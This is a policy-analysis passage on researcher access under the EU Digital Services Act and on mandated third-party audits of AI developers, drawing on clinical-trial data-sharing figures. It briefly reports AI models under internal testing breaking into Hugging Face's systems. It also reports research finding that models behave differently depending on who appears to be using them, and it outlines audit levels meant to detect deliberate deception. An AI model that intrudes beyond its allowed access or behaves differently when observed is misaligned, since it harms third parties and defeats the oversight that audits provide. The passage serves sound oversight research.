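Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the opening, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 11% of what the 103 researchers alone had planned for the first six months, even though anyone eligible could apply. The survey had spread through networks of interested researchers and was not meant as a precise forecast, but the shortfall is too large for that alone to explain. There is a similar gap between interest and action with trial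 data, where most enquiries to YODA about unlisted trials led to no request.

However, 49 applications is a normal start compared with the trial platforms. The rate is about 88 a year, similar to CSDR's in its early years.

The outcomes so far are much worse than CSDR's. A Commission official said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that the process was improving after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). There was still no approval in mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said regulators ask several rounds of questions before they even consider approving an application (conference talk summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

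In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team was refused access to TikTok data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, applied on the day the scheme opened. They wanted to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, and two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator refused the request 114 days later because it failed five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because it had sent the evidence in a language the Irish authority does not officially use. It had also given too little detail about data security, its independence from commercial interests and why it needed so much data.

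Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this but still support the law. They write that they prepared the application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that required help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They now advise researchers not to apply until they are fully prepared. This is sensible for each team, but it will keep the number of applications low.

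Some applicants who drop out may have found an easier route. By June 2026, the German regulator had forwarded three requests to Ireland, of which one had failed and two were still open. Applicants had withdrawn another six because they could use the simpler route for public data, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). The Commission's total of 49 applications may leave out withdrawn or refused requests, since it described all 49 as under assessment in May, although Ireland had refused at least one in February. If so, researchers had submitted more than 49.

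Under the simpler route, the chance of approval depends heavily on the company. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to Snurblog, the site where Bruns publishes conference notes. The Commission has fined X €120 million for breaking the act, and X has challenged the decision in court. Even with a legal right to access, it can therefore take years of enforcement before companies treat researchers alike.

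### Requests about AI under the same law

Some of the 49 applications concern AI features, but the Commission does not say how many. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation, filed one in the scheme's first week. It asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the organisation as already using its access, but Weller later said that regulators had approved nobody, which suggests that it was still waiting.

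OpenAI will soon face such requests too. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The classification is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ordinary chat might count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has settled this.

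Article 40 gives researchers a right to data for studying risks to society, such as harm to elections or children. They could use it to learn which news sites ChatGPT cites, or to see the results of experiments OpenAI has run on its users. It does not clearly entitle them to retrain a model or examine its internal states, so even a large number of requests to OpenAI would be little evidence of demand for AL2 or AL3 access.

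### Taking 100 requests through the trial record

Suppose researchers send AI developers 100 requests under a new law, and those requests have the same outcomes as requests on the trial platforms. The CSDR column uses figures from April 2024, and the Vivli column uses figures from October 2026.

| Stage | At CSDR's rates | At Vivli's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 64 | 47 |
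| Contract signed | 51 | 49 |
| Access provided | 49 | not reported |
| Published so far | 17 projects | 29 publications, including abstracts and theses |
| Eventually published | about 34 projects | not known |

The last row assumes that 68% of projects with access eventually publish, the rate at CSDR. Vivli's signed contracts slightly outnumber its approvals because its published totals are inconsistent.

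At these rates, about half of the requests would lead to access and a third to a paper. This assumes that AI researchers write proposals as good as those of trial researchers, and that developers cooperate as readily as the drug companies that chose to join the platforms. The second assumption looks optimistic because some companies would resist the law. If AI developers differed as X and TikTok have in approving requests for public data, they would approve between 25 and 75 of the 100 requests, depending on which company received them.

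Few of the projects might check a developer's claims about its own model. In most counts, between 1% and 4.5% of trial-data requests were for reanalysis. At that rate, one to five of the 100 requests would be for such checks, and at most one or two checks would be published. But AI researchers may well have different priorities. Tests for dangerous abilities, the main subject of the proposals for deeper access, bear directly on whether a developer's safety claims are true. If half of the requests were for checking such claims, the same approval and publication rates would give about 17 published checks. The estimate therefore depends much more on why people apply than on how many are approved, and the trial record is a poor guide to why AI researchers would apply.

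### When a model changes before access arrives

The median wait from submission to access was five months for four proposals that CSDR received in 2021. A study of trial data usually remains useful after such a delay, because doctors may prescribe the drug for decades. But as of late 2026, AI developers often replace a leading model within months.

Suppose a developer has a one-in-eight chance each month of replacing its leading model, so a model leads for eight months on average. The chance that it still leads after a five-month wait is (7/8)⁵, or 51%. About 25 of the 49 teams with access in the CSDR column would then start work on a model that still leads. If access took two weeks, about 46 would.

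Trial-data projects take roughly three years from request to publication, and almost no AI model would still be current by then. AI researchers can work much faster because they can run many tests in days and post results online without waiting for a journal. Their delay would come mostly from the approval process, so slow approval would do more damage than it does for trials.

A result can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They recommend that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Testing before release does not fully solve the problem, because the company may change the model during the 20 business days that the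 code allows for testing.

Some findings last longer, because a method for getting around one model's safeguards may also work on its successor, and customers may keep using an older model after a new one appears. Developers would help researchers study such cases by keeping old versions available. Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to have lasting access to the same version so that they can repeat one another's tests.

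Lawmakers could also separate approval of the researchers from approval of the model. A team that passed the checks once could then test each new release without repeating them. Article 40 requires a separate application for each platform, which partly explains why 103 researchers planned 602 applications.

### What low use would mean

If a new law mandating access drew only 100 requests in its first year, opponents could reasonably question its cost. Developers would have to build and staff secure systems even if few people applied, and regulators would need experts to judge the proposals. Most curious researchers could make do with the public version or an open-weight model. Governments could instead rely on commissioned audits, in which a named body is paid to check a company, so that checks would not depend on volunteers. Brundage and colleagues favour professional auditors with deep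 access, though they list a shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems.

Supporters could answer that the first-year figures mostly reflect how hard it is to apply. In the Irish survey, 58% of researchers named secure funding as a barrier, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Only 16% had full funding for their planned work, and another 20% were still arranging it or could not get it until they had the data. Only 39% could use the kind of secure computing environment that the most sensitive data may require. The survey also found that 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms.

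The trial record partly supports this answer, since the SPRINT contest drew more entries than CSDR received proposals in any year up to 2019. But the contest also offered prizes, and many trials that were ready to use have received no requests. Money and simpler forms would help people who already have a question, but would do much less to interest people in a model that few want to study.

So far, Article 40 fits the supporters' explanation better. Researchers have little reason to spend weeks applying to a scheme that had approved nobody in almost 11 months, and nobody yet knows what successful applications would achieve. If applications stayed near 90 a year after regulators had cleared the backlog and granted some teams access, weak demand would be the likelier explanation. To distinguish between the two explanations, regulators would have to publish how many applications were withdrawn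 and why.

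## Would mandated access to AI models find enough to justify its cost?

Nobody can yet calculate whether a law giving outsiders access to AI models would be worth its cost, because nobody knows how much harm a check prevents or how expecting one affects developers. Experience with clinical trial data suggests that the answer depends heavily on who does the checking. Volunteers who behaved like the users of trial data would complete too few checks to find much. Paid auditors working through a sample of a company's claims could find more, at roughly $1 million or more per audit.

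### The terms of the calculation

The value of a mandate, counting only its use for checking developers, is:

*(checks completed × chance that a check finds a material error × harm avoided per error) + effect on developers who expect a check − cost − security losses*

A material error is one that would change whether a developer should release or use a model, or with what safeguards. It is equivalent to an overturned conclusion in medicine. The calculation leaves out new research, which was most of what trial data sharing produced.

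| Term | What the trial record supplies | What is known for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checks completed | One or two published checks per 100 requests | About 17 per 100, if half of the requests were for checks |
| Chance of finding a material error | None in 30 trials from samples chosen in advance; upper limit 9.5% | No comparable sample |
| Harm avoided per error | Possible to estimate for a widely used drug | Unknown |
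| Effect on developers | Better reporting after a 2007 US law; nothing on data sharing itself | Unknown |
| Cost | A few thousand dollars per trial in platform fees, plus staff time | About $300,000 to several million dollars per audit |
| Security losses | No privacy breach in YODA's first ten years | Unknown, but potentially much larger |

Suppose that 5% of checks find a material error, which is within the limit from the trial audits. At the trial platforms' rates, developers would have to handle 1,000 to 2,000 requests before volunteers found one such error. If half the requests were for checks, about 120 requests would be enough.

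Audits allow a similar calculation in money. If an audit costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of finding a material error, 20 audits cost $20 million and find one error on average. Leaving aside deterrence and security, they pay for themselves only if correcting that error prevents at least $20 million of harm. If the chance is 1%, the correction must prevent at least $100 million of harm.

An analyst can estimate the harm a drug does. If a million people take a pill that gives one in 1,000 a heart attack each year, withdrawing it prevents about 1,000 heart attacks a year. No one can do this for AI, because public reports of failures rarely include how much people used the system. Analysts therefore can't use *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, to estimate how often agents fail.

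Single incidents give only a rough idea of the scale. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives no sum in its account of the incident.

### Whether developers' published results hold up

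Outsiders have never checked most of the results that developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers had done 68% of these evaluations internally. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reports that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models include a third party's evaluation.

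The research group Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
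| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developer's score was higher in six cases and averaged 1.1 points higher across all seven, but chance could explain that too. Epoch's margin of error was too large to detect gaps smaller than about four to six points, so the test rules out large exaggerations but not small ones.

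The result is the AI equivalent of a successful reproduction, and it has a similar weakness. Anyone who can use a model can run GPQA Diamond on it, so a developer who inflated the score would expect to be caught. This makes the match weak evidence about the results that a mandate would open up, which come from private tests and unreleased models. *How We Built This*, an unsigned project page with data up to March 2026, also describes a small average gap between developers' and outsiders' scores, but it lists 27 problems with its own method.

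In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch tested the released version the following April and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, presented this well-known discrepancy as a gap in OpenAI's performance claims. Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and the set of problems had changed. But a customer who relied on the first figure would still have expected too much of the product.

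Reuel and colleagues found many more mismatches. They identified 181 cases in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. This is not an error rate, because the threshold ignores chance variation and organisations often test in different ways. Even for GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that common testing programs word the instructions differently and use different settings.

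Better documentation would settle many of these cases without any new right of access. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings that another tester would need, such as the limit on an answer's length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of results. Where developers and outsiders both reported a score, developers supplied none of these settings and outsiders supplied 17% of them.

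### Hazards that outsiders have found

Many outside tests look for dangerous behaviour rather than errors in published scores. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) reviews 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and colleagues extracted 1,120 findings from these reports and classed 211 (19%) as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.

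That 19% cannot serve as an estimate of the chance of finding a material error. A developer may have already disclosed a hazard, so an adverse finding need not contradict the company's claims. One report can also contain several findings. Evaluators choose which models and dangers to study, and they may not write up tests that find nothing, much as reanalyses that confirm a trial's results are hard to publish.

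Other pressures keep unfavorable findings out of the published record. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators may publish only after the company has reviewed, and possibly redacted, their findings. Developers also choose whom to invite. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents outside assessment partly as a way to confirm safety claims, and a company with that aim may invite testers to examine areas where it expects to do well. The published findings could therefore overstate or understate how often outsiders would find a problem in a random sample.

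Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. They do not report how many tests found nothing, so these cases show that outside testing can work, but not how often it does.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic examining some of its internal safety systems, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of its kind. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case. Anthropic had also volunteered, and a typical outside researcher would get much less access than three weeks inside a company.

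A finding prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center study counted 179 of the findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. If developers actually corrected only the remaining 14% of significant problems, the $1 million audits would break even only if the average harm at stake were about $140 million, instead of $20 million.

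The share of problems corrected is probably higher than 14%, because a company can fix a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Casper also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues and both access proposals by Charnock and colleagues, so much of the case for outside scrutiny comes from overlapping groups of people. But the low figure reflects poorly on existing outside evaluations, which makes it more credible coming from a supporter of outside scrutiny.

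### Volunteers and paid auditors

Open requests and commissioned audits would probably find different things, because volunteers pick questions that interest them, while paid auditors check a company even when the work is dull or unpublishable.

Suppose a developer publishes 200 claims about a model's safety, and 10 are wrong. Volunteers check the two that look most suspicious, each of which has a 20% chance of being wrong, so they find 0.4 errors on average. Auditors check 40 claims at random and find two errors on average, with a 90% chance of finding at least one. Each volunteer check is four times as likely to find an error, but the auditors make 20 times as many checks. The auditors can also estimate how many of the other 160 claims are wrong, which the volunteers can't do from two hand-picked claims.

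Volunteers have other advantages. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that independent outsiders bring a wider range of expertise than developers and their contractors, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly to new problems. An example from medicine offers some support for this. A student noticed that an influential ivermectin trial looked wrong, and an auditor checking a sample of trials might not have included that one.

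The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed design for commissioned audits. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The AALs are separate from the access levels (ALs) that Charnock and colleagues proposed the same month.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
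|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some of the model's internal values, test logs and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
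| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very elaborate deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access plus checks on computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers (those whose models are within about a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

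AAL-2 comes closest to the trial audits, because its auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether the company did them as described. It goes further than most of those audits did, because the auditors also run their own tests and compare the model they are examining with the one customers use. They can therefore find fault with the company's choice of method as well as its calculations. A law could require them to draw the sample at random, so the company could not steer them towards its best work.

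Illinois has adopted a version of this approach. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety policies. Some companies have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic has promised to host outside evaluators continuously, and on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

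### What can go wrong with a paid audit

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audits until the companies collapsed in scandal. They want the industry to move away from having companies pay their auditors directly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers already fund some of the organisations that help evaluate their models.

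Auditors who work inside a company face a subtler pressure, because they may befriend the people they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called giving auditors desks alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, raised a similar concern about auditors who go for Friday drinks with the people they are meant to criticise. But he also said that auditors need to talk to staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Companies could rotate auditors to limit these friendships, but they would lose people who know the systems.

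Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If a law lists the tests that a model must pass, developers will prepare for those tests, and the list will be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the aims of an audit, letting auditors choose and change their methods, and setting up a public body to inspect the auditors, as the United States did for financial auditing after Enron.

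A mandate could remove another flaw in voluntary arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings appear. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the published assessments would then omit some of the worst results.

### Whether the prospect of a check changes behaviour

Deterrence could easily be worth more than the errors auditors find, because it can affect every claim a developer makes, not only the audited ones. Suppose developers publish 1,000 safety claims a year, of which 8% are wrong, and auditors check 50 at random. They will find about four errors. If the prospect of an audit reduces the share of wrong claims to 6%, developers will make 20 fewer errors, and auditors will find about three.

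The evidence from medicine is indirect. Ross cites three studies of trials before and after the 2007 US law on registration and summary results. Trials after the law were more likely to be registered and to have posted results, which mostly reflects compliance. But journals were also more likely to publish them, and to publish them without a misleading interpretation. The law did not directly require either, so both could be signs that sponsors take more care when anyone can compare a paper with a public record. But journals were also tightening their own rules in the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two causes.

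No comparable evidence seems to exist for sharing patient-level data. Ross reports that Johnson & Johnson now runs all its trials with the intention of sharing them, but he lists this as a gain in efficiency. Planning to share makes the data cheaper to prepare, and it may or may not make the results more accurate. Researchers could test this by counting changed outcomes, missing patients and failed reproductions in trials whose sponsors knew from the start that outsiders could request the data, and in similar trials whose sponsors did not.

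With AI, regulators could run a cleaner test of whether the prospect of an audit reduces errors. Each developer would list its safety claims, and the regulator would randomly choose half of the topics and announce that auditors might check those. After publication, auditors would check a sample of claims from both halves. If 4% of claims were wrong on the topics open to audit and 8% on the rest, the prospect of an audit would have halved the error rate. The regulator would also have to count the claims, because a developer might respond by publishing fewer or vaguer ones.

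Deterrence also requires consequences. If auditors check one claim in 20, a company that gains $1 million from an exaggeration will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than $20 million when caught. The Belfer Center's figures suggest that an adverse finding often has few public consequences for a developer, so audits might deter very little unless they lead to penalties or bad publicity.

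### The case against a mandate

Charnock and colleagues expect developers to pay audit fees and to spend engineering, security, legal and management time vetting evaluators, supplying devices and supervising visits. They argue that much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and that the findings could support risk reports that California law already requires. Annual AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost at least $10 million in fees, a small sum for an industry that spends many billions on computing. The same rule could seriously burden a small company, which is a reason to limit it to the largest developers.

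YODA's clean record on privacy is only partly reassuring about the risk of leaks from AI audits. Few criminals want the records of an old drug trial, but rival companies and foreign governments may want a leading model's weights or details of its training. If a leak would do $1 billion of damage, even a one-in-1,000 chance of one per audit would mean an expected loss of $1 million, doubling the cost of a typical AAL-2 audit. No one seems to have measured the real risk.

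*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the conflict between an evaluator's need for access and a developer's need for secrecy. Other industries have reduced this conflict. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues propose similar rules, and argue that inspecting systems on the developer's premises can be safer than sending access credentials over the internet.

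Audit reports can also leak trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings only to the audited company and an oversight body. A business that uses the model would learn what affects its own use, and wider audiences would get anonymous summaries. This protects the secrets, but it would make it hard for an independent researcher to tell whether the audit was any good.

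**Misleading findings.** YODA's record on spurious safety alarms is also clean, but few of its users set out to challenge a trial. False alarms may be more common in AI, where a different prompt or setting can change a score. Charnock and colleagues argued in January that deeper access and more time would reduce them, because evaluators could repeat surprising tests and learn how the developer ran its own tests. If they are right, poor access causes some of the false alarms that opponents cite as a reason not to improve it. Letting the developer correct factual errors and publish a reply would also help.

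False reassurance may be the greater danger. A trial's records stay the same whoever analyses them, but the research group Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them, though the effects were small on average. Tests can also lag behind the technology. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, but a model that answers questions safely may still do damage when it can use tools and work unsupervised.

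Low demand for trial data is a good argument against an expensive system that relies on volunteers, but a weaker one against commissioned audits, where the shortage is of qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and developers can usually pay such people more. Auditors may also refuse the riskiest work if a much richer company could sue them over an honest report. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers as auditors and giving them limited legal protection. Both would take time, and a mandate that took effect first might produce many shallow audits.

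Opponents could add that outsiders have already found 211 hazards, mostly without any legal right of access, and that companies have publicly addressed few of the serious ones. They could argue that requiring companies to respond to findings would therefore do more good than giving outsiders a right of access. The Belfer Center study recommends both, with follow-up checks on whether the fixes worked. Requiring a public response to every serious finding within, say, 60 days would cost developers far less than hosting auditors, but it would not address problems that outsiders cannot find without access.
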